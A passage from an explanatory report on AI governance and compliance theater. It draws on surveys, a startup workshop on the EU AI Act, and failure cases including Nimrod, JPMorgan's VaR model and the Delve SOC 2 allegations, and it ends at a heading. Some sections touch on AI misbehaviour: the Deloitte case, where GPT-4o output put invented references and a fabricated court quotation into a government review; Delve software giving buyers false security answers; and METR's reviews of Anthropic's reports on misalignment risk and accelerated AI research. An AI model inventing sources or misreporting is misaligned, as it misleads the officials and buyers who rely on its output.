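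Deng and colleagues worry that the new roles and committees could turn into "symbolic compliance" if they don't affect decisions about products. They propose that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they found. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly assessing their own field's work. Most of the studies examined predictive models such as résumé rankers rather than generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia.

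### How people fill in the documents

Three of the studies show what people do when they have a form or a tool to use. Each shares at least one author with the review.

Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). The practitioners answered questions like those on a datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset's origin, contents and limits. Researchers had designed such forms partly to make people think about harm, but the participants mostly didn't connect the questions with fairness or transparency. They also had trouble judging what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. Although nobody was trying to deceive anyone, a reader checking a completed form for signs of bias might have learned little from it.

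People can also run a test without understanding the result. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Agathe Balayn and colleagues studied developers who use software packages that calculate measures of fairness. Deng and colleagues report that many of these developers applied every measure in the package without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to justify the model. A reviewer who asks only whether a company tested its system would miss this. Suppose the freight company's analyst calculates ten fairness measures for the ranker and reports only three, because they look good. The report would still be accurate and include real test results.

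*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), by Michael Madaio and colleagues, is more encouraging. Data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their products and built them into tools they already used. Earlier research had found that such checklists seldom became part of anyone's daily work. Rewriting an item takes some thought about its purpose, but it also lets a team remove awkward questions, so a company would want to know which ones the team removed.

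Some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. Like the American diversity committees, these employees have a responsibility and a measure of how well they meet it, but the committees' yearly figures counted managers, while these targets assess documents. An employee whose bonus depends on documents has a reason to write better ones, but no extra reason to fix the system they describe.

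### Fourteen EU requirements at one startup

For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) had a startup's development team go through the EU's AI Act one requirement at a time, whereas most interviewers ask about compliance in general. The startup makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk under the Act, but its managers wanted to be ready in case stricter duties applied later. Jarvers is the company's AI governance officer, which gave the researchers access that outsiders rarely get.

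In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes. Jarvers had condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements in six groups. The participants split into three teams, wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, and proposed ways to meet it. All eight then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed.

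| Group of requirements | Impact | Effort | One of the first tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Mostly high | Mostly low | Check where the product tells users that they are dealing with AI |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Mostly high | Mostly low | Describe the existing oversight, with screenshots |
| Performance evaluation, including logging and security | High | High | Install a logging tool |
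| Technical documentation | Low | High | Draw diagrams of the system's architecture |
| Data governance | Low | High | Draw a diagram of how data moves through the system |
| Risk management | Low | High | Update the existing risk management system |

The developers put technical documentation under "Money Pit", the chart's label for high effort and low impact. They did so because they considered its value beyond compliance "negligible" and someone would have to update it every time the product changed. They also put formal risk management there, because they already looked for risks whenever they tested, debugged or reviewed code. They saw the Act's auditable process as rigid and mainly useful to auditors.

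The team couldn't work out which of the Act's data governance rules applied to a startup that builds on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies train. Documentation was also less attractive because the European Commission had not published the simplified form that the Act promises small companies, so any file the team wrote might have needed rewriting.

Logging was popular because the developers wanted it anyway. Customers' error reports were often incomplete, and a log would show what had happened. Two developers spent about 32 hours installing the tool, under a time limit set by the chief technology officer, who was worried about a customer's deadline. The tool has already helped with customer support, but it doesn't fully meet the Act's logging rules. It records which customer organization used the system but not which person checked a result, which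 the Act requires certain high-risk systems to record.

The other follow-up work was smaller. Checking the notices that tell users they are dealing with AI took about two hours, and the company didn't have to change anything. The architecture diagrams took about eight hours and covered only part of the required documentation.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think the ratings depended on who benefited from each requirement, a question that came up during the workshop. The developers took requirements seriously if they helped users or the developers themselves, and saw those that helped auditors as box-ticking. But the researchers don't recommend dropping the auditors' requirements, because "external oversight of self-interested organizations requires evidence." They are right. Developers who built a system gain little from a description of it, but an accident investigator or a customer's lawyer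 may have no other information. The chart's "low impact" ratings therefore reflect only the views of eight people who already knew the product.

When they rated risk management, the developers seem to have objected to the formal process, not to testing. Article 9 also requires tests against thresholds that the provider sets in advance, but the workshop's proposal under that article was to update the company's risk management system and explain it to the team. Proposals for measuring the AI's performance came under performance evaluation, which the developers rated as high-impact.

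This startup is also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so the study gives a rare view of how a certified company can govern AI in practice. Before the workshop, AI governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One task afterwards was to tell the team about the risk management system the company already had under the standard. The developers apparently weren't using that system, though they may still have handled risks well.

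One workshop at a company that prepared voluntarily can't show how common any of this is. Participants also had a reason to be polite, because they answered the surveys under their own names for a colleague whose job was governance. Even so, seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Some were more positive about governance than before, but the researchers followed the company for only eight weeks, too short to tell whether that would last.

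### Privacy officers and engineers

Privacy researchers had already found that their findings depend on whom they interview. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States and Europe. Many seemed to have real influence and were pushing their companies to take privacy seriously.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and lawyers who write privacy notices. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) reports that privacy barely figured in the design of many products. Engineers tended to understand it narrowly, often as keeping data secure. Encrypting customers' location history, for example, helps secure it but doesn't address whether the company had a good reason to collect it.

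Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal company documents. The companies it describes had privacy offices, training and impact assessments, yet kept designing products to collect as much data as possible. Waldman, following Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, attributes this to compliance staff working out what vague privacy laws require. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI.

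The two accounts of privacy work can both be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers with a strong reputation in their field, who probably worked at better companies than average, and Waldman's interviewees weren't a random sample either. An officer can also sincerely describe a program that the engineers have hardly noticed. The startup's governance officer knew the certified risk management system well, while the developers needed an introduction to it. A survey of the officer alone would have recorded that the company had such a system.

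### EY's survey of 202 decision-makers

The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. It announced in September that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI and autonomous systems (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarizes the results.

| Result | Who the percentage refers to | What it leaves open |
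|---|---|---|
| 98% have a formal AI governance policy | All respondents | Whether employees follow it |
| 26% cannot detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems | All respondents | Whether the other 74% have tested their detection |
| 47% say that governance was bypassed to deploy AI sooner | Possibly only companies that are piloting or using agents | How often, and for which systems |
| 92% found problems through formal assurance reviews | Only companies that use such reviews | How many companies that is, and how serious the problems were |

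If 98 percent of respondents' companies have a policy and 26 percent can't detect unauthorized agents, at least 24 percent have a policy but can't detect agents that violate it. The true share is probably higher, because a respondent whose company has never found an unauthorized agent may conclude that there are none when the company's software can't detect them. Planting a harmless test agent would show whether the company can detect one, much as undercover testers checked security at airports.

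The 47 percent figure doesn't show how often companies bypass governance, because a company that skipped one approval in an emergency gives the same answer as one that skips them every month. It also covers only the bypassing that executives know about. It is unclear whether the figure describes all respondents or only those at companies with agents, but this matters less. Neely mentions it in a sentence about the 91 percent of companies that are piloting or using agents, while Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, applies it to AI decision-makers in general. If it refers only to companies with agents, the share of all respondents is still about 43 percent.

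According to Neely, the assurance reviews in the survey changed deployment decisions as well as finding problems, so they would pass half of the working test for compliance theater. The other half is whether reviewers examined the systems or only the files. But the 92 percent figure is less impressive if EY asked whether a company's reviews had ever found a problem. If each review has a 40 percent chance of finding one, the chance that five independent reviews all find nothing is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, so about 92 percent of companies with five reviews would have found at least one problem.

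The figure is also less certain if it comes from only a few companies. If only 25 of them used assurance reviews and 23 found problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 98 percent. "Problems" could also mean either a biased ranker or a missing signature. In the Australian audit reports that Hutchinson and colleagues studied, most corrective actions concerned paperwork.

Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, suggests asking when a review last changed a deployment decision, and thinks "never" is a sign of an untested record. This is a good question for a board to ask. "Never" means very little after two reviews, but after 50 it means either that the company builds unusually good systems or that its reviewers can't stop bad ones.

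### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give very different figures for what sounds like the same thing. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports a PEX Network survey of more than 200 professionals in which only 43 percent said their organization had one, compared with 98 percent in EY's survey. Much of the gap is probably real, because EY questioned senior people at very large public companies, which have legal departments and outside auditors. But "policy" can mean a page of principles or a detailed procedure, and less senior employees may not know about a policy that exists.

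Definitions matter even more for AI agents.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | Business executives | 95% of organizations do not let agents make fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions without human review |
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions |
| EY and Oxford Economics | The same leaders | 6% can monitor agents, detect problems and recover from them, across most or all of their agents |
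| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries | 21% have a mature governance model for agents |

The Grant Thornton result in Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* makes companies look cautious, while the 41 percent figure in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* makes many of them look reckless. Both could be true of the same company. Suppose the freight company lets an agent approve fuel purchases of up to $50,000 and has a manager look over the list every Friday. An executive there could call these decisions material but not high-stakes, or could count the Friday check as human review. Neither survey would show whether the manager reads the list.

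The 6 and 21 percent are also hard to compare. EY and Oxford Economics asked about specific abilities and counted them only if they covered most or all of a company's agents. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* lists clear limits on agents' decisions, real-time monitoring and audit trails among the abilities that Deloitte thinks most companies lack. But whether a company is "mature" is a judgment, and a company with three agents may become mature sooner than one with 3,000.

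Even a single survey can mislead. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 executives in the Grant Thornton survey said their company couldn't pass an AI governance audit. According to Insurance Business, the question was about passing one within 90 days. A company with good controls and scattered records might need six months to get its files in order, and would give the same answer as a company with no controls. A company with excellent files might expect to pass easily even if its controls were weak. Grant Thornton also found that only one in five organizations had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure. This is better evidence about safety because it concerns whether something happened, though respondents could still count a short discussion as a test.

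Some questions ask for facts that executives can hardly know. In a poll of 500 US technology leaders, described in *The velocity paradox*, 52 percent of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. Executives can estimate this share, but they can't count projects that nobody reported. In the same poll, EY (2026) found that 45 percent of technology executives knew of a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorized AI tools in the past year. That figure doesn't separate confirmed leaks from suspected ones. A company that monitors its network closely may also report more leaks than one that doesn't, just as factories reported more injuries once they kept proper logs.

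Executives may not be good judges of controls either. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, an average of 12 percent answered correctly. The figure for chief risk officers was 11 percent. EY decided which answers were correct, and some of its choices may be debatable. Still, a company whose leaders can't match controls to risks could sincerely report strong governance, and making the survey anonymous would not correct that mistake.

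EY, Deloitte and Grant Thornton all sell help with the problems their surveys describe. Jackson and McLain (2026) present EY's September results in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and McLain helps lead EY's American assurance practice on AI. EY's *Know Your AI* advertises evidence, controls and human oversight as the start of AI accountability. These commercial interests don't make the figures false, but they do affect which questions get asked. A firm that sells reviews has more reason to ask whether reviews find problems than to ask how many clients paid for one and changed nothing.

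The link EY reported in December between connected controls and savings may only reflect selection, since well-run companies can have both. An executive who has just paid for a control system also has a reason to believe it saves money.

In a more useful survey, researchers would question an executive and an engineer at the same company separately, and ask both for details they could check, such as which AI system's launch was last delayed by a review, and when. If the executive described a strict review process but the engineer had never heard of a delay, the researchers would know which records to ask for.

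## Case reports: failures behind complete paperwork

Surveys have to rely on what executives say about their companies' controls. After a fatal crash or a loss of several billion dollars, investigators can read the emails, question the engineers and compare what they learn with the official paperwork. Their reports contain the most detailed accounts of how organizations with complete paperwork missed a serious danger, but they can't show how often this happens.

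Investigators usually open a system's safety file because something has already gone wrong, and few ever read the files of systems that didn't fail. Suppose 1,000 systems have complete safety files and 20 of the systems fail. If 15 of those 20 files omit a serious hazard, and 735 of the other 980 have similar gaps, the share is 75 percent in both groups, so a gap doesn't help predict which system will fail. An investigator who read only the 20 files would not see this, and the gaps would seem to explain the failures.

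Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he also told the ending judged it more likely than those who read only the account. An investigator who knows which pipe started a fire will be struck by an old memo about that pipe, though the engineer who received it may have had 200 memos about other pipes. It is fairer to ask what reviewers would have found if they had done the job they were given.

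### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed section of a hot pipe. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls the accident the biggest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War.

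A safety case should have caught the danger. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defense technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's 2009 review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

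On paper, the three organizations had identified the aircraft's hazards and dealt with them. But the review found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one that later destroyed the aircraft, and had given its customer the impression that the job was finished. The project team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the risk from the hot pipe "tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, without reading the reports at all.

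Reviewers could have caught this failure at the time by reading the reports and counting the unfinished entries, without knowing which pipe would start a fire. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, and Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* mentions several earlier incidents that should have served as a "wake up call".

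Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence, but some of it predated a significant change to the aircraft. The RAF had added equipment for refueling in midair during the Falklands War, and the fire broke out minutes after such a refueling. The belief also made the safety file pointless, because no entry in it could change a decision if everyone was already sure the aircraft was safe.

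Investigators would normally have had only the Nimrod's safety case to examine, but Haddon-Cave looked further and found similar problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Most of those covered equipment that hadn't crashed. This makes it less likely that the Nimrod file was unusual, but it also means that a bad safety case is a weak predictor of an accident.

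He believed a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted shorter documents, called "risk cases", written by people close to the equipment. A website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, accuses him of ignoring audits that had found the ministry's airworthiness system failing well before 1998, when he said its decline began. If this is true, the ministry had even more warning than the review suggests. The dispute does not affect the evidence about the open hazards.

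### A risk model at JPMorgan

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Its positions were so large that traders elsewhere nicknamed one of its London employees the "London Whale".

The bank limited such bets partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012, the growing positions pushed VaR over the limits for both the office and the whole bank. At the end of that month, the bank approved a new model for the office, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, back under its limit, although it had not sold anything.

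The office had long thought that the old model exaggerated its risk, so wanting a new one was not suspicious in itself. The bank had a separate Model Review Group to validate models, as its supervisors' 2011 guidance advised. But according to the report that JPMorgan's own task force published in January 2013, the reviewers asked for only limited comparisons of the model's predictions with actual losses. They recorded that an employee ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets and that this was error-prone. They still approved it, on condition that the office automate the process, but the office didn't, and nobody followed up. The task force thought that pressure from the office might have made the reviewers hurry.

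The spreadsheets did contain an error, which the reviewers had not found. One step measured how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates. Someone had entered the sum instead of the average. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations are:

- *intended: (110 − 100) ÷ 105 = 9.5 percent*
- *entered: (110 − 100) ÷ 210 = 4.8 percent*

Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every movement looked half as large as it was. The task force concluded that this probably lowered the VaR. A reviewer could have found the error by recalculating a few rows by hand.

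The headline of GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* summarizes the task force's view. That view suited the bank's senior managers, because a spreadsheet error is easier to admit than failing to stop a bet that was visibly growing. Other limits gave plenty of warning. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. By April 17, an internal email reported that the office had exceeded one limit by 1,074 percent and been over it for 71 days, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's findings.

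These limits were thresholds set in advance, as the working test requires. The bank measured positions against them and sent out the results, but it had no one who would make the traders reduce their positions when they exceeded the limits.

Rival traders noticed the giant trades, and newspapers reported them in April. In May the bank disclosed the losses, withdrew the new model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank had approved the model conditionally, much as the freight company approved its résumé ranker on condition that recruiters receive training. Such conditions only make the approval look more careful in the minutes unless someone checks by a fixed date that they have been met and can switch the system off.

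### How a SOC 2 report reaches a buyer

Software buyers usually can't inspect a vendor's security, so they ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls. An independent accounting firm then designs tests, examines evidence such as access logs and training records, and gives an opinion. The vendor pays the firm, as Gujarat's polluting plants paid their auditors. The vendor then shares the report with buyers, usually in confidence, and their security teams read it or just file it.

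Many small vendors also use a compliance platform, a company that supplies policy templates, collects evidence and often introduces the auditor. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, was one of these. It promised to use AI to get companies ready in days, and raised $32 million in July 2025.

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an email claiming that the company had exposed their draft audit reports in a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. The fullest version of the accusation is *Delve*, an early 2026 post by deepdelver, a pseudonymous writer who works for a former customer. The post compares the leaked reports with how a SOC 2 report is supposed to be produced.

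| Part of the report | Who should write it | What deepdelver says about Delve's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor | Delve's template contained the favorable conclusion in advance |
| Management's assertion | The vendor, often from a template | The vendor added a signature |
| Description of the system | The vendor | Standard text, plus a few paragraphs and two charts from the vendor |
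| Controls, tests and results | The vendor lists the controls; the auditor designs the tests and writes the results | The tests and results came from the same template |

### What the Delve documents show

Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files, 493 contain the same sentence about scanning devices for threats, in the part that should describe each company's own security. Some of that repetition is innocent, since accountants use standard wording and small software companies buy similar products. The drafts that customers had not finished filling in are harder to explain, because they already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion while the company's description and signature were still blank.

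The results are also odd. All 259 of the Type 2 reports, which cover how controls worked over a period, stated that the auditor couldn't test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customers had left. If each company had a 98 percent chance of losing no customers during its audit period, which is generous, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.98^259, or about half a percent. All 259 reports also listed insurance against cyberattacks as a control and stated that the auditor couldn't test it because there had been no attacks, even though an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy.

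Other accusations rest more on the word of deepdelver and fellow customers. In their account, Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, gave every customer a risk assessment with the same ten risks, and recorded security training for employees who had done none. They say it published a web page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had started work. The post alleges that over six months, nearly all of Delve's customers went to one of two audit firms that signed whatever they received.

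Delve denied the accusations. Its chief executive told customers that the email was AI-generated and its claims false, that an employee's mistake had exposed the spreadsheet, and that their audit reports remained valid. The company also published an account of its process, in which it said that no two reports were the same. The chief executive described the leaked files as drafts. If so, an auditor could in principle have replaced the template's conclusions before signing.

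The accusers compared the reports themselves, and their comparison is not a finding by a court, a government investigator or the AICPA. Any of these could settle the main question by obtaining the signed reports and the auditors' working papers, which should record what each auditor examined and when. The template would look like clumsy drafting if the working papers contained separate tests for each customer, but without such tests nobody could defend the opinions as audits.

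The main witness, a Delve customer, also has a reason to put all the blame on Delve. The writer's company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it lacked time to correct them, and when Delve's software used those policies to answer a buyer's security questions, the company let the false answers stand. This admission also makes the account more believable in some respects, since it reflects badly on the writer.

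The company could have noticed the problem from the price before signing. Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, the specialists would have earned only $30 an hour. The writer says Delve delivered only an automated scan.

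According to deepdelver, quite a few large companies accepted the report without looking at it, but other buyers asked for the results of the penetration test, which didn't exist, and the writer's company lost several deals as a result. Those buyers found the problem without any leaked files, by asking for one piece of the evidence behind the report.

If Delve did invent evidence, it committed fraud rather than compliance theater. The buyers engaged in compliance theater by requiring reports they never opened, so an honest report would have protected them only slightly better.

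### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the Deloitte case, the flawed document was itself a control. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm's Australian branch about A$440,000 for an "independent assurance review" of the rules and software that automatically penalize unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. An earlier automated scheme, Robodebt, had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, so Australia had good reason to want an outside check.

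The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book supposedly written by a colleague of his. He had never heard of the book, and it was outside her field. It did not exist, and neither did some other works in the reference list. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment in a Robodebt case. The Australian Financial Review made the errors public in August.

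In October the department posted a corrected version. The new version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o, through software the department licensed and hosted. Of the original 141 references, 127 remained. Deloitte agreed to give up the last installment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

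At least two organizations had a chance to catch the errors before Rudge did. Deloitte delivered the report under its own name, and the department accepted and published it. Their public statements don't show who reviewed the draft at either one or whether anyone tried to open the references, so it is unclear whether a review step was missing or a reviewer didn't look at the sources. A sign-off sheet would resolve this only if it recorded what the reviewer had checked.

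Checking a small sample of the references would probably have exposed the problem. If all 14 of the missing references were invented, a reviewer who looked up 20 of the 141 at random would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one invented reference. The check would have taken perhaps two hours, and the report cost A$440,000.

Deloitte reported that officials could not trace some of the system's rules back to the law they were supposed to apply. That is a serious finding about a system that cuts people's income, so it would be unfair to dismiss the whole review because of its footnotes. But Rudge told Guardian Australia that the corrected version had replaced single invented references with several real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, the references were there to make the report look researched, and replacing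 them improved how it looked more than it improved the evidence for its claims.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A 2026 review of the AI company Anthropic went differently because the reviewers could compare the company's report with its internal data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its own systems. One risk is that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems, so the company's safety policy includes a warning threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

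In a report published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of harmful behavior by its models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than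 "less than two".

The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have concluded that the company was clearly below its threshold, when its own staff were unsure. A single figure just under a threshold is less suspicious than the cluster of such readings from Gujarat's auditors, but it is still a good reason to publish the number and its uncertainty instead of saying which side of the threshold it falls on.

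In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

That judgment drew on much more than the text of the report. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. They saw secret training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but had no access to the models themselves and had not asked for it.

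Outsiders who track only public releases can miss a model that has been helping Anthropic's researchers for months. When unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that pattern.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff were not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate from the main benchmark index was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

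Access also let METR discount weak evidence. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher with only a questionnaire might have reported that number, but METR could compare it with the benchmark trend, and treated it as very loose evidence.

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that something had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

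| Question | What METR could examine | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public report match the private one? | Both versions | The private wording that METR was able to publish |
| How fast were the models improving? | Scores and internal release dates, including for unreleased models | The published estimate and how it changes under other assumptions |
| How much of the speedup came from AI? | Interviews and figures on training, computing power and staff | METR's guess of about 80 percent, but not all the evidence for it |
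| Would something soon slow progress down? | Internal evidence on possible bottlenecks | Mostly METR's word, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR did not endorse the explanation, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

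In May, METR (2026) had less information to work with. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, and expected the company to revise the public text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report and is based only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a document can test its reasoning, as METR did in May, but they have to trust its figures.

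It is hard to tell whether METR's review changed a decision. METR had no power to delay a model. In the week the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have reached this conclusion without METR. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

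Anthropic also chose to let METR review it, and could refuse individual requests. A company with more to hide would be less likely to invite a review, so this case is no more typical than the Nimrod crash. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congressional investigators could read the redacted evidence and check whether it supports METR's conclusions, without publishing details that would help other developers.

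## Failures the evidence predicts in company AI governance

Few companies will let outsiders study their internal data for eleven weeks, as Anthropic did, so most failures of AI governance will stay private until something goes wrong. Evidence from older fields and public documents still gives good reason to expect six failures. Researchers have rarely measured any of them inside companies, which limits how strong the evidence for them can be.

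| Prediction | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Managers classify systems so that the strict rules don't apply | Published inventories and hiring audits | Moderate that it happens, weak on how often |
| Inventories fall behind AI agents and vendors' new features | Government audits and reporters' comparisons | Moderate for missing systems, weak for agents |
| Employees copy assessments or have AI write them | Comparisons of documents; tests of AI models | Strong that copying happens, weak on how often |
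| Approval boards almost never refuse | Interviews and theory | Weak |
| Human reviewers sign without the time or authority to object | Randomized experiments | Strong that people follow bad advice, moderate for everyday work |
| Corrective actions change the document and leave the system alone | A study of workplace safety audits | Weak for AI |

### Classifying systems out of scope

A high-risk label creates work for the people who assign it, and they can often avoid the label by describing the same software differently. Systems rated too low also tend to stay that way, because companies send their reviewers to the ones labeled high-risk and nobody rechecks the rest.

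A company can avoid a rule by adding a human reviewer, just as it can by changing how it describes a system. The EU's general privacy law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021) pointed out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such wording gives organizations a reason to add someone who approves whatever the software proposes. Official guidance warns against this, but a regulator would have to examine the reviewer's work to notice it.

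Federal agencies relabeled several AI systems around their 2026 deadline, and most of the New York employers that replied to researchers said the hiring law didn't cover them. Some of these decisions were probably right, so these cases are better evidence of the motive and opportunity to mislabel than of how many labels are wrong.

An employee could look for inventory entries whose description changed while the software stayed the same. If "ranks applicants" became "organizes applications" in April, and the vendor released no update that spring, somebody should ask why. For a proper test, outsiders could watch people use 200 randomly chosen systems and grade each one without seeing the company's label. If the company's labels were too strict about as often as they were too lenient, the errors would look like ordinary confusion, and the prediction that labels tend to be too lenient would be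 wrong.

### Inventories that fall behind

An inventory is usually most accurate just after its yearly review. Suppose the freight company lists all 100 of its AI tools in January. Each week after that, employees build or switch on five new agents and vendor features but register only one. After 26 weeks, the inventory lists 126 of the company's 230 tools and features, or 55 percent. Entries for listed tools can also become outdated, since vendors keep changing their systems through updates that customers may not fully see, as Frimpong notes.

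The Small Business Administration's two unlisted fraud systems show that an organization can miss important AI without trying to hide it. The evidence on agents is thinner and comes mainly from EY's survey, in which a quarter of executives said their companies couldn't detect unauthorized agents.

If most registration dates fall in the month before the yearly review, employees are registering tools for the review instead of when they start using them. An administrator can also count the agents in the company's approved assistant and compare the total with the inventory, which should take minutes. The prediction would be wrong if visitors to a random sample of teams six months after a review found that the inventory listed the agents and new vendor features in use as often as it listed purchased software.

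### Copied and machine-written assessments

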